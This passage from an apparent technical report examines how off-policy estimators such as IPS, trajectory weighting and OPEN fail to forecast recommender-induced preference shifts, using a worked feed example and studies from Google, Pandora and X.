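For the policy with C, the proportions are 0.2 × √0.09, 0.3 × √0.20 and 0.5 × √0.40. Scaled to sum to 100%, they give the best log for evaluating this policy, which shows A on 12% of visits, B on 26% and C on 62%. This log would show the guilt-inducing message more often than the new policy, which uses it on 50% of visits. That is because the design aims to reduce the error of the estimate, and the actions that contribute most to the error are the ones that the new policy uses often and that work well.

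A company would more likely start with 1%. Each showing of C would then have a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and in 1,000 visits about ten people would see it and four would click. One click more or less would move the estimate by 0.05, and the standard error would be about 0.10, nearly as large as the old policy's click rate. The table shows how many visits it would take to estimate the new policy's value with a standard error of 0.01, using IPS on a log or running the new policy live.

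| Design | Share of visits that show C | Visits needed | Times visitors see C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small exploration | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Larger exploration | 10% | 10,300 | 1,030 |
| Uniform choice among A, B and C | 33% | 2,900 | 960 |
| Best logging policy for this target | 62% | 1,800 | 1,140 |
| Live run of the new policy | 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Whichever design the company picks, visitors see C about 1,000 times. A small exploration rate spreads these showings over more visits without reducing their number. In the 1% design, a doubly robust estimator with an accurate reward model would reduce the number to about 600. If the company had a long log of A and B, a simple study of C alone would also need about 600 people to supply the missing click rate with the same precision. With the log, the company doesn't have to test A and B again, but it still has to show C to people to get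 evidence about it.

The method from Tran-The and colleagues divides the work this way. It learns what it can from the old log and tries actions on live users only when the log does not cover them well, aiming to do so as few times as possible. To learn about an uncovered action, though, it still has to try that action and observe the response. The researchers tested the method on existing datasets, not on people.

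For ordinary content, exploration can be worth the burden on users. Zhang and colleagues used random insertions from late April 2022 to correct Kuaishou's normal viewing figures for each category, and checked the correction on data from early May. A separate correction for each category had an average error of 0.025, against 0.053 for a single correction across all categories. Users probably found the random videos tedious, since they watched much less of them, but the app drew them from a pool of 7,583 videos already filtered for spam such as advertisements.

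That filtering also limits what the data can teach about manipulation, since random insertions reveal only how people respond to material the platform was willing to show to anyone. The designs that need the fewest visits have a similar limit. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from a uniform policy. But such a policy never shows the other 9,990 items, and a tactic nobody expected to work would be among them.

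Exploration logging can therefore help evaluate a manipulative tactic only if the system uses that tactic on people. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing actions uniformly at random can be ethically prohibitive when some of them are undesirable. On a feed with a million visits a day, an exploration rate of 1% means 10,000 showings a day, and the method doesn't require the company to tell those visitors or ask their permission. Showing a mildly guilt-inducing message to a few hundred people may be tolerable, but randomly encouraging drug use in people who say they are tempted would not be.

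The alternative is to run an acknowledged experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interacted with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers built real-world stakes into the decisions and measured both how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

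A company could also try to make exploration more acceptable by leaving out the people most likely to be hurt, such as visitors who have mentioned distress. The log would then have no record of the tactic being used on them, so any estimate of its effect on them would again depend on an assumption about how they compare with everyone else.

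## Why does a one-step estimate miss the way a new policy changes its users?

Random exploration can add message C to the log, but the company would still not know how visitors would respond after months of seeing it. Replay and IPS are one-step estimators, which treat each visit as a separate event with one context, one action and one reward. But a policy that runs for months affects the same people repeatedly, and its earlier actions may have changed them. These changes can matter a great deal even when the log covers every action, as the example of videos A and B shows.

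Suppose each visitor is in one of two states that the log does not record.

| State | Click rate for A | Click rate for B | What can change the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.15 | Seeing B turns the user hooked with probability 0.5 |
| Hooked | 0.05 | 0.40 | Seeing A turns the user calm with probability 0.5 |

Under the old policy, a calm user sees B on 20% of visits and so becomes hooked with probability 0.1 per visit. A hooked user sees A on 80% of visits and calms down with probability 0.4 per visit. When 20% of users are hooked, as many users become hooked as calm down, so the share stays constant. The average click rates are then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09 for A and 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20 for B, the same as in the log.

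The company now considers always showing B. Each logged showing of B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so IPS estimates a click rate of (40 × 5)/1,000 = 0.20. This is correct for each user's first visit under the new policy. But half of the remaining calm users become hooked at each visit, so 60% of users are hooked by the second visit and 80% by the third. The click rate rises to 0.30, then 0.35, and in the long run every user is hooked and the click rate is 0.40.

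### What the estimators average over

Let d₀(x) be the share of visits with context x while the logging policy runs, and d_π(x) the share once the target policy has run long enough for the shares to settle. Let V(π|x) be the average reward the target policy earns in context x.

A record with context x and action a enters the log with probability d₀(x) × π₀(a|x). The importance weight turns this into d₀(x) × π(a|x), which corrects the choice of action but leaves d₀(x) as it was. Replay on a uniform log keeps records in the same proportions. Both methods therefore estimate

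Σₓ d₀(x) × V(π|x),

while the deployed policy would earn

Σₓ d_π(x) × V(π|x).

The error in the one-step estimate is the estimate minus the policy's true value, Σₓ [d₀(x) − d_π(x)] × V(π|x). For a policy that always shows B, this is (0.8 − 0) × 0.15 + (0.2 − 1) × 0.40 = −0.20, so the estimate is 0.20 too low. Like the error from unsupported actions, this error does not shrink as the log grows.

Full support does not fix the error either, because the error comes from how often each context occurs, not from missing actions. The feed showed B on 20% of calm users' visits and 20% of hooked users' visits. The weights average exactly 1 and the effective sample size is 200, so the log passes both routine checks.

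The size of the estimate's error depends on how much the new policy changes the mix of users. In this example, the share of users who are hooked eventually equals the share of visits on which the feed shows B.

| Share of visits showing B | Users hooked in the long run | IPS estimate from the old log | Long-run click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 20% (old policy) | 20% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
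| 30% | 30% | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.156 | 0.208 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.400 |

The one-step estimate is nearly right for a small update, but a company could reach the bottom row through a series of small updates. If it raised B's share by ten percentage points at a time and collected a new log after each change, no estimate would miss the long-run click rate by more than 0.025, but every user would still end up hooked.

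### Why recording the state does not change the answer

An evaluator might blame the missing information about users. If the log had recorded each visitor's state, it would contain the following.

| State | Visits | Showings of A | Clicks on A | Showings of B | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 640 | 64 | 160 | 24 |
| Hooked | 200 | 160 | 8 | 40 | 16 |

For the policy that always shows B, IPS still gives (24 × 5 + 16 × 5)/1,000 = 0.20. The direct method also gives 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20, even with a perfect reward model, because it averages its predictions over the logged visitors.

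Without the extra column, people's response to B seems to double after the new policy launches, while with it, each state's response stays fixed and the mix of states changes. Either way, the estimate leaves out a preference shift that the company caused.

An evaluator who knew that everyone would become hooked could use the recorded state to calculate the correct click rate of 0.40. To learn from the log that users become hooked, the evaluator has to follow the same users from visit to visit. Estimators that weight whole sequences of visits try to do this, as do user models learned from logs.

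### Drift that would have happened anyway

Users also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as the season, a news event or a fashion. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls this passive non-stationarity, and it calls changes that result from the system's own past actions active non-stationarity. This report uses the plainer names outside drift and policy-caused drift. Both can occur at once.

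Chandak and colleagues illustrate the danger of confusing changes that a policy causes with changes that come from outside. In their example, a robot earns 8 for walking through its daily task and 10 for running, but running wears out the motors, which lowers later earnings from both. An evaluator who attributes the decline to outside causes will find that running earns more than walking every day, so the robot keeps running and the damage gets worse. If the robot mostly ran while the log was recorded, estimates of what walking would have earned also fall over time. Extending that trend into the future would predict a decline that walking does not cause.

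The feed could cause the same confusion. If it had launched recently with only calm users, B's click rate would climb from 0.15 towards 0.20 as some of them became hooked. The company could mistake this for a growing public taste for sensational videos, even though showing only A would reverse the rise.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, analyse estimators under outside drift. In their model, contexts and rewards come from a distribution that may change with time but does not depend on what the logging policy does. They assume that a policy's value moves by at most k between one record and the next. Suppose an evaluator wants the current value and averages over all t records in the log. The newest record is up to date, the oldest may be off by k(t − 1), and the average may be off by up to

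k(t − 1)/2.

The possible bias of IPS therefore grows with the length of the log. If the value can change by one ten-millionth per record, an average over a million records may be off by 0.05.

Their remedy is to rely on recent records. The sliding-window estimator applies IPS only to the latest τ records, which limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2. In the same example, a window of 10,000 records lowers the limit to 0.0005. A shorter window has fewer records, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/τ. The exponential-decay estimator keeps every record but multiplies its weight by a number slightly below 1 for each step of its age.

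Jagerman and colleagues tested these on simulated users built from records of the music site LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. They sorted real users into ten groups and created one artificial user whose tastes moved from one group's to the next. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) on the music data.

| Estimator | Gradual change | Sudden changes | No change |
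|---|---|---|---|
| IPS on the whole log | 0.078 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| Sliding window | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Exponential decay | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.038 |

The new estimators roughly halved the error when tastes changed gradually and did somewhat worse than plain IPS when tastes stayed the same. They also helped with sudden changes, which the theory does not cover. But Jagerman and colleagues chose the window lengths, 10,000 records for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious, by comparing estimates with the true values in the simulation, which an evaluator with only a log could not do. Other versions estimate k from the log and adjust the window as they go, but the researchers tuned those versions' own settings in the same way.

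Recent records are no better than old ones if the new policy would cause the drift. The feed's old policy keeps the share of hooked users at 20%, so B's click rate is about 0.20 in both the first thousand visits and the last thousand. Any window therefore gives an estimate of about 0.20 for the policy that always shows B. An estimator that adjusts its window would detect no drift and use a long window. Users who would click at 0.40 become common only after the company launches the policy.

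### How Google measured what its ads did to users

To separate changes caused by a policy from those caused by outside events, a company can assign people at random to different policies and keep them there. Outside events then affect both groups alike, so a growing difference between them comes from the policies. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes using this method on Google's search ads to measure "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness". These terms mean that people become less or more inclined, respectively, to click on ads because of the ads they have already seen.

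Hohnhold and colleagues could not measure the slow effect of an ad change on users just by running a long A/B test. The change also has an immediate effect on clicks, which varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and the slow effect is often much smaller. They found it basically impossible to remove this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

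Their first design adds a period at the end in which both groups receive the same ads. Any difference in clicks during that period must come from what the groups saw earlier. But no result is available until the treatment ends, which can take several months.

The second design gives results while the experiment is still running. One group of cookies, the identifiers that websites store in browsers, receives the new system throughout. Each day, the experimenters also draw a new second group from cookies that normally get the old system, and give it the new system for that day only. Both groups see the new ads that day, but only the first has a history with them, so the difference in their behaviour is the change that the new system has caused.

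In the feed, assuming one visit a day, the single-day group would click on B at a rate of 0.20, and the long-term group would eventually reach 0.40. IPS estimates the 0.20 rate because its records also come from people shaped by the old policy. A one-step estimate therefore leaves out the gap between the two groups, which Google's design measures.

Assigning a policy at random for each display, as ZOZOTOWN and CyberAgent did, would shrink the measured gap between the policies. If half of all visits went to the old feed and half to the policy that always shows B, 60% of users would end up hooked in both groups, and the measured gain would be 0.184 instead of the true 0.288.

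The ending period can also miss the change in users. If the company returned everyone to the old mix of videos, users who had seen only B would click at a rate of 0.12 on their first visit, and the others at 0.112. The gap is small because hooked users differ mainly in how they respond to B, which the old mix seldom shows.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In all ten groups, people's willingness to click shifted at the same learning rate and then settled at a new level. Their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, judged by relevance and by the page an ad led to. Google then changed how its auction ranks ads. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short-term tests might have favoured showing more.

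This is strong evidence that a system can change how people respond to it. The groups were randomly assigned and ran at the same time, and the effect appeared for many different changes. People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, but Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because that would require ad quality to predict which cookies are unusual. The results are group averages, so they are weak evidence about individuals. Each study took about three months, so even Google ran few of them.

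### What later live experiments found

Changes in behaviour can take much longer than three months to show. In an experiment covering almost 35 million people, Pandora, an internet radio company, kept listeners at nine levels of advertising for 21 months, from 2014 to 2016. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, found that listeners' sensitivity to ads was three times what a one-month test would have shown. They suggest that people take time to notice a change in advertising and that listening habits adjust slowly.

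The researchers also tried to estimate the same effects from ordinary records, without using the random assignment. Their regressions suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, when more ads actually increased them. These were not propensity-weighted estimates, so the failure does not carry over directly to IPS. But a one-month listening log would miss the slow part of the response, whichever method the evaluator used.

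A policy can also change what users do later without changing what they like. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform boosted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

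Luo and colleagues argue that many users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had rarely shown them any. Once the campaign produced clicks on such videos, the recommender learned to show more of them. If so, users' tastes stayed the same, and the policy changed because it retrained on data from the campaign. A one-step estimate would miss this too, since it assumes that the target policy's probabilities stay fixed after launch. The episode also shows that a lasting rise in engagement does not prove that preferences shifted.

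On the social network X, the feed affected users through the accounts they chose to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, became somewhat more conservative on policy priorities and current events, and were more likely to follow conservative activists.

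The accounts someone follows are part of a feed's context, so by changing whom people followed, the policy changed its own future contexts. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants would have seen afterwards. The feeds of those who had been moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. An evaluator using a log from the chronological feed would have had only the old lists of followed accounts.

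### Where the effects have been small

The same experiment found no effect on which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. The significant changes in attitudes were about a tenth of a standard deviation and appeared only among users who had started on the chronological feed. These users were about a quarter of the sample and had chosen that setting themselves, so they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

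Participants who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not change their political attitudes. An earlier study on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no detectable effect from the same switch. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to. If so, a test that removes an algorithm cannot show how the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it.

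Short exposure to partisan recommendations also had little effect on people's political attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). The experiments varied how partisan the recommended videos were. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is good evidence that one sitting does not polarise people much, but it cannot rule out slower changes of the kind that Google and Pandora measured over months.

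## Can estimators that follow whole user histories recover the change?

A one-step estimate misses changes that happen between visits, and recovering them requires knowing which visits belong to the same person. Suppose the feed's log covers five visits by each of 100,000 users, still without recording who is calm and who is hooked. Starting from the log's mix of users, a policy that always shows B would produce click rates of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875 on the five visits. The average is 0.3225, whereas IPS on single visits estimates 0.20.

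### Giving each history one weight

Trajectory importance sampling treats each user's sequence of visits, called a trajectory, as a single record. Its weight is the product of the importance weights of all the visits:

w = [π(a₁|x₁)/π₀(a₁|x₁)] × [π(a₂|x₂)/π₀(a₂|x₂)] × … × [π(a_T|x_T)/π₀(a_T|x_T)]

Here T is the horizon, the number of visits the evaluator follows. For the policy that always shows B, a user who saw B on all five visits has a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125, and everyone else has a weight of zero. Only 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 of users saw B five times running, or about 32 of the 100,000. The old feed chose their videos at random, so on average they responded as any user would have responded to five showings of B. The estimate is therefore right on average:

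0.00032 × 3,125 × 0.3225 = 0.3225

The evaluator does not need to know who was hooked. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and those of the user's starting state, clicks and changes of state. The user's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the history's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other. Calculating this ratio requires a correct propensity for every visit.

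Per-decision importance sampling uses the same histories more efficiently. A choice on the fifth visit cannot affect a click on the second, so the method weights each click using only that visit and the earlier ones. A click on B at the first visit counts as 5, a click at the second visit counts as 25 if the user saw B both times, and so on. The estimate for the first visit draws on about 20,000 users, and only the estimate for the fifth depends on the 32 who saw B every time. With 100,000 users, the standard error of the average click rate falls from 0.068 to 0.027.

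### How the variance grows with the horizon

The table shows how many users it would take to estimate the average click rate of "always B" with a standard error of 0.01.

| Visits followed | Users who saw only B | Trajectory weighting | Per-decision weighting | Live run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 39,000 | 22,000 | 950 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 4.7 million | 710,000 | 450 |
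| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 15 billion | 585 million | 240 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this growth the curse of horizon. Self-normalising often helps. For five visits, it would cut the standard error of trajectory weighting from 0.068 to about 0.038, because the estimate becomes the plain average over the 32 users. But it cannot make up for histories missing from the log, and Liu and colleagues note that in the worst case any estimator's error grows exponentially with the horizon.

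Small policy changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy shows B on 30% of visits instead of 20%, the effective sample size is about 55% of the users after ten visits and about 0.2% after 100. If it shows B on 60% of visits, the effective sample size is 0.1% after ten. Estimators that follow whole histories therefore work best for small changes, where the one-step estimate was already nearly right.

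### Keeping only some of the weights

An evaluator can limit the variance by multiplying only the most recent weights. Using only the current visit's weight gives the ordinary IPS estimate for "always B", 0.20. Including one earlier visit gives 0.30, two give 0.35 and three give 0.375, while the policy's long-run click rate is 0.40. Each extra visit halves the error but multiplies the largest weight by five.

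Recommender developers face the same choice when they train on logs. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions, to maximise the total reward over a listening session. A like earned a reward of 1, and playing a track earned up to 0.1, depending on the share played. They multiplied up to ten importance weights to correct each training step, where earlier work had used one.

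They then compared the resulting policies offline using a doubly robust estimator. The policy trained with ten weights scored 0.631, about 1% higher than the 0.625 for the policy trained with a single weight. Using 15 weights brought no further improvement.

The evaluation also shows how unreliable multiplied weights can be on real data. The logged sessions earned 0.59 on average. For the new policy, per-decision weighting estimated 1.47, while a model of user feedback estimated 0.54. Matveev and colleagues attribute the high estimate to capped weights and imperfect propensities, which they had to estimate from the log. But when rewards cannot be negative, capping weights can only lower an estimate, so the propensities are the more likely cause. Errors in each visit's propensity multiply over a session, as the weights do.

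The researchers have not run the policy live, and they say offline evaluation cannot fully replace an A/B test. The user histories also end with the session, so the method would not detect a taste that develops over several weeks.

### Weighting states instead of histories

Liu and colleagues avoid long products by weighting the state a user is in, regardless of the path that led there. A state is everything about the user that affects the next response and the next change. In place of a history's weight, each record gets

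[d_π(s)/d₀(s)] × [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)],

where d₀ and d_π are again the shares of visits under the logging policy and, in the long run, the target policy. The number of factors stays at two, whatever the horizon.

For the feed, suppose the log does record who is calm and who is hooked. Under the old policy, 20% of visits come from hooked users, and under "always B" all of them eventually do. The state weight is therefore 0 for calm users and 1/0.2 = 5 for hooked ones. A hooked user's click on B counts 5 × 5 = 25 times. The log of 1,000 visits contained 16 such clicks, so the estimate is

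16 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.40,

which is the long-run click rate. About 100,000 visits would bring the standard error down to 0.01, if the visits were independent and the state weights known.

The evaluator cannot observe d_π, since the new policy has never run. Liu and colleagues show that the evaluator can find the state weights from the log's transitions between visits. For each state, the evaluator takes all the visits that led into it and multiplies each previous state's weight by the weight of the action taken there. The average of these products must equal the weight of the state the visits led into.

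In the feed, 800 of every 1,000 transitions lead into the calm state. Only 80 of them start with a calm user who saw B, and those have an action weight of 5. No hooked user becomes calm after seeing B, and showings of A have a weight of zero. If w is the weight of the calm state, then

(80 × 5 × w)/800 = w,

which holds only if w = 0. The weights must average 1 over the log, so the hooked state, with 20% of visits, gets a weight of 5. With many states, Liu and colleagues search for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying all these conditions at once.

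They illustrate the advantage with a circle of positions. One policy moves clockwise with some probability, and the other moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Both policies spend equal time at every position, so every state weight is 1. The variance of the history weights, however, grows exponentially.

In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method's estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy. They became more accurate as the histories grew longer, whereas estimates from history weighting became less accurate. The method also did better than history weighting in simulations of a pendulum and traffic lights. None of these tests involved people, and in each the simulator supplied the full state.

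Logs of people's behavior seldom record the state that matters. If the feed's log leaves out who is hooked, every visit appears to come from the same state, so the state weight is 1 and the method gives the IPS estimate of 0.20 again. Chandak and colleagues point out that later estimators built on the same idea also need the state to be recorded. An evaluator could use a stand-in for the state, such as whether the user's previous video was B. But some users who saw B last time are still calm, so the estimate would be 0.30, the same as keeping two weights.

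The log must also contain people in every state the new policy would produce. If the old feed had never hooked anyone, the log would contain no hooked users to give extra weight to.

### Learning how performance changes

Chandak and colleagues propose a method called OPEN for drift caused by the policy itself. The log is a series of episodes, each with its own sequence of actions, and the system's actions in one episode may change conditions in the next. OPEN tracks a single number, the target policy's performance, from episode to episode, and does not need a record of the state.

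The method assumes that performance may change but the way it changes stays the same. The probabilities of what the target policy would earn next time must depend only on what it would earn now and which policy is running now. In the example of the robot that wears out its motors by running, today's earnings and whether the robot runs today would be enough to predict tomorrow's earnings, using the same rule every day.

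OPEN then works as follows.

1. For each past episode, estimate what the target policy would have earned under the conditions at the time, using per-decision weights. The result is a series of noisy estimates.
2. Correct the changes between episodes for the logging policy's influence on them. OPEN multiplies each episode's estimate by the previous episode's full weight. On average, this gives what the target policy would have earned if it had also been running in the previous episode.
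3. Fit a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one.
4. Apply the rule repeatedly, starting from the latest episode, to forecast future performance.

Step 3 needs care because the current performance is only an estimate, and noise in a regression's input pulls the fitted slope towards zero. If the noise is as large as the performance itself, an ordinary regression through the origin finds only half the true slope, even with unlimited data. Chandak and colleagues correct this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is related to the true input but not to its noise. Their instrument is the estimate from one episode earlier. A preliminary regression predicts the current performance from that earlier estimate, and the main regression uses the prediction in place of the noisy estimate. They prove that the fitted rule converges to the true one if the relationships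 are linear, the earlier and current estimates are correlated, and the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy would take.

The feed meets OPEN's main assumption. Treat each visit as an episode and pool the visits of many users. The click rate of "always B" is 0.15 for a calm user and 0.40 for a hooked one, so it identifies the state. After one more showing of B, the rates are 0.275 and 0.40. Both cases fit the same line:

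next click rate = 0.2 + 0.5 × current click rate

Starting from the log's average of 0.20, the line gives 0.30, 0.35 and 0.375, and the values approach 0.40. The evaluator can fit the line using three successive visits at a time, however far ahead the forecast goes.

### How well OPEN has worked

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated tasks. They used 2,000 logged episodes to make a forecast for the next 200, and ran 30 trials at each speed of change.

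- **The robot.** The log came from a policy that mostly walked, and the target policy ran more often.
- **A car climbing a hill.** The car's engine lost power in proportion to how fast the car had been driven.
- **Air ambulances.** Four ambulances served 34 zones. They became slower with use, while the number of urgent calls rose and fell for outside reasons.
- **Diabetes treatment.** The simulated patient's body changed over time, whatever the treatment.

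OPEN was compared with three alternatives: one that ignored change, one that used only the latest 400 episodes, and one that fitted a trend over time as if the policy caused none of the change. The method that ignored change worked well when conditions stayed the same, but its error grew as change became faster. OPEN usually had the lowest error when conditions changed, including in the diabetes task, where the policy did not cause the change. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely between trials.

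In one run of the robot task, the target policy's estimated earnings fell slowly while the log was recorded, because the robot was mostly walking. OPEN correctly predicted that they would fall faster once the target policy was running. A trend fitted to the log would have missed this faster decline, and someone worried about manipulation would want to be warned of it.

The tests give little evidence about people, since three of the simulators model mechanical wear with a simple rule that the researchers wrote. OPEN also gives a single estimate without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using OPEN "as-is in safety critical settings would be irresponsible".

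### When human preferences would break the assumption

Chandak and colleagues describe a motor that wears out without any loss of performance until it breaks down, so its past performance gives no warning. Similarly, a user may trust a service less each week but keep clicking as before until they leave. Suppose hooked users in the feed burned out and quit after 50 showings of B. Their click rate would be 0.40 at both the second showing and the forty-ninth, so users with the same click rate would have different futures.

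A longer record sometimes solves the problem. If performance rises and falls in a regular cycle, the evaluator can tell which way it is heading from two past figures but not from one. OPEN allows for this by predicting from several past episodes (400 in the experiments). A longer record would not help with the users who burn out, because their earlier click rates are identical too.

The way users change may also shift over time. The first guilt-inducing messages might make people more responsive, until they recognise the tactic and start to resent it. If the log covers only the first phase, OPEN would project that phase's trend forward.

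People also change at different rates. If 2% of users become dependent on the feed and everyone else slowly loses interest, average performance could hold steady for some time. An evaluator would need to fit a separate rule for the vulnerable group, which requires knowing who is in it.

### Predicting later outcomes from early signals

Companies often want to know an outcome that takes months to observe, such as whether users are still active a year later. A common approach is to learn from old data how early signals like clicks and likes predict the later outcome, then run the new policy briefly and make a prediction from its early signals. This relies on an assumption called surrogacy, which is that the later outcome does not depend on the action once the context and the early signals are known.

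Manipulation could easily violate surrogacy. People who click out of guilt give the same early signal as people who click out of interest, but they may feel differently about the service a month later.

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) relax the assumption in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They split the expected later outcome into a part that the early signals predict and a part that still depends on the action. They estimate the first part by weighting each record by how much more or less often its early signals would occur under the new policy, and the second with a model fitted to the log.

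For the feed policy that shows B on 60% of visits, 72 of the log's 112 clicks were on A, with an importance weight of 0.5, and 40 were on B, with a weight of 3. Every click therefore gets a weight of

(72 × 0.5 + 40 × 3)/112 = 1.39,

and visits without a click get 0.95. These weights vary much less than 0.5 and 3, so the estimate is less noisy. The price is that a click on A and a click on B count the same, and the model has to supply any difference in what follows them. Saito and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds or if the model correctly predicts the difference between any two actions with the same early signals.

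Saito and colleagues tested the method on a music-streaming platform, where about four million randomly chosen users received one of three policies for three weeks in May 2023. The early signals came from day 7, and the "long-term" outcome was streaming on day 21. Across the three policies, a standard doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error 9% to 15% higher than the new method's. The two-week gap is short compared with the months over which Google and Pandora saw users change, and Saito and colleagues suggest testing longer-term outcomes.

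Their formula also links one action to one later outcome. In an ordinary log, the old policy chooses everything the user sees in between, so the formula estimates what happens when only one choice changes. In the feed, a user shown B once has a 60% chance of being hooked at the next visit, which falls to 25% by the fifth visit under the old policy. Under "always B", 95% of users would be hooked by the fifth visit.

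Two papers evaluate policies that act repeatedly. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) combines short-term data from the new policy with complete histories from the old one. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) also allows actions that are missing from the older data. Both methods need the new policy to run for a while, so they shorten a human trial but don't replace it.

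### Forecasting next month from the calendar

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's value at a chosen future date. The method uses recurring features of time, such as the day of the week or the season. To estimate the value on a Saturday next month, it applies importance weights only to the Saturdays in the log and multiplies those weights by 7, because Saturdays make up a seventh of the records. A reward model fitted to the whole log accounts for differences that the calendar feature misses.

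The log must contain records that share the chosen feature with the future date. The remaining bias depends on how much responses to the same action change between the logged dates and the future one, beyond the change the model predicts. Shimizu and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed existing ones on synthetic and real recommendation data.

Their formulation lets rewards change with the date but not with what the policy showed earlier. This suits patterns such as weekend listening or holiday shopping. In the feed example, 20% of users were hooked on every Saturday in the log, so the weighted records give an estimated click rate of 0.20 for "always B".

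### Which preference shifts a log contains

All these methods can work in the feed example because the old policy showed B often enough to hook some users, and some of those users saw B several times in a row. An evaluator can reweight these cases to forecast the results of a policy that produces more of them.

If the change were slower, and hooking someone took 30 showings of B in a row, the old feed would produce such a run with a probability of about 1 in 10²¹. Per-decision weighting would still be unbiased in theory, but no log of realistic size would include the change. A method that learns from shorter stretches, such as OPEN, would not detect it either, because nothing happens in the first 29 visits.

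Logs of ordinary recommenders have the same weakness when the recommender randomises each choice separately, because everyone receives roughly the same mix over time. If Pandora had given each listener a random amount of advertising every hour, hardly anyone in its log would have had 21 months of heavy advertising.

If the company randomised users instead of visits, as Google and Pandora did, its log would record slow changes. Assigning 1% of the 100,000 users to see only B would give about 1,000 complete histories under that policy, compared with 32 under the old feed. But those 1,000 people would have to stay on the sensational feed for as long as the company wanted to forecast.

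## Can a model of users learned from logs forecast how their preferences will shift?

Estimators that reweight whole histories can use only the histories in the log, which left 32 of 100,000 users for a policy that shows B five times in a row. Researchers can instead learn from the log how people change, then simulate them under the new policy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before a company deploys a recommender. Earlier simulations relied on hand-written rules for how tastes change. Carroll and colleagues infer the changes from logged behaviour, and write by hand only the rule that connects a person's tastes to their choices.

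### Inferring tastes from choices

The model represents a user's preferences at step t as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x. The value the user gets from an item is the dot product u_t · x, which is highest when x points in the same direction as u_t. At each step the recommender shows a slate and the user picks one item from it. The log records the slates and the choices, but not the user's preferences or anything else in the user's mind that affects how those preferences change.

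The assumed choice rule, a standard one in economics called conditional logit, is

P(user picks x) ∝ s(x) × exp(β × u_t · x),

where s(x) is the share of the slate made up of items like x, and β sets how consistently the user picks what they like. With β = 0 the user picks at random from the slate, and with a large β they nearly always pick a favourite.

A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns that distribution into a prediction for the next slate:

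P(next choice) = Σ_u P(choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history).

Training adjusts the network until the choices that users actually made get high probability, so it needs no data on preferences themselves.

In the feed, the hidden preference is whether a user is calm or hooked, and the assumed rule is the click rate for each video in each state. Among users who see B on two visits in a row, 30% click on the second showing. That is 60% of the way from the calm users' rate of 15% to the hooked users' rate of 40%, so the network would learn that about 60% of users are hooked after a showing of B.

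### Simulating a policy that has never run

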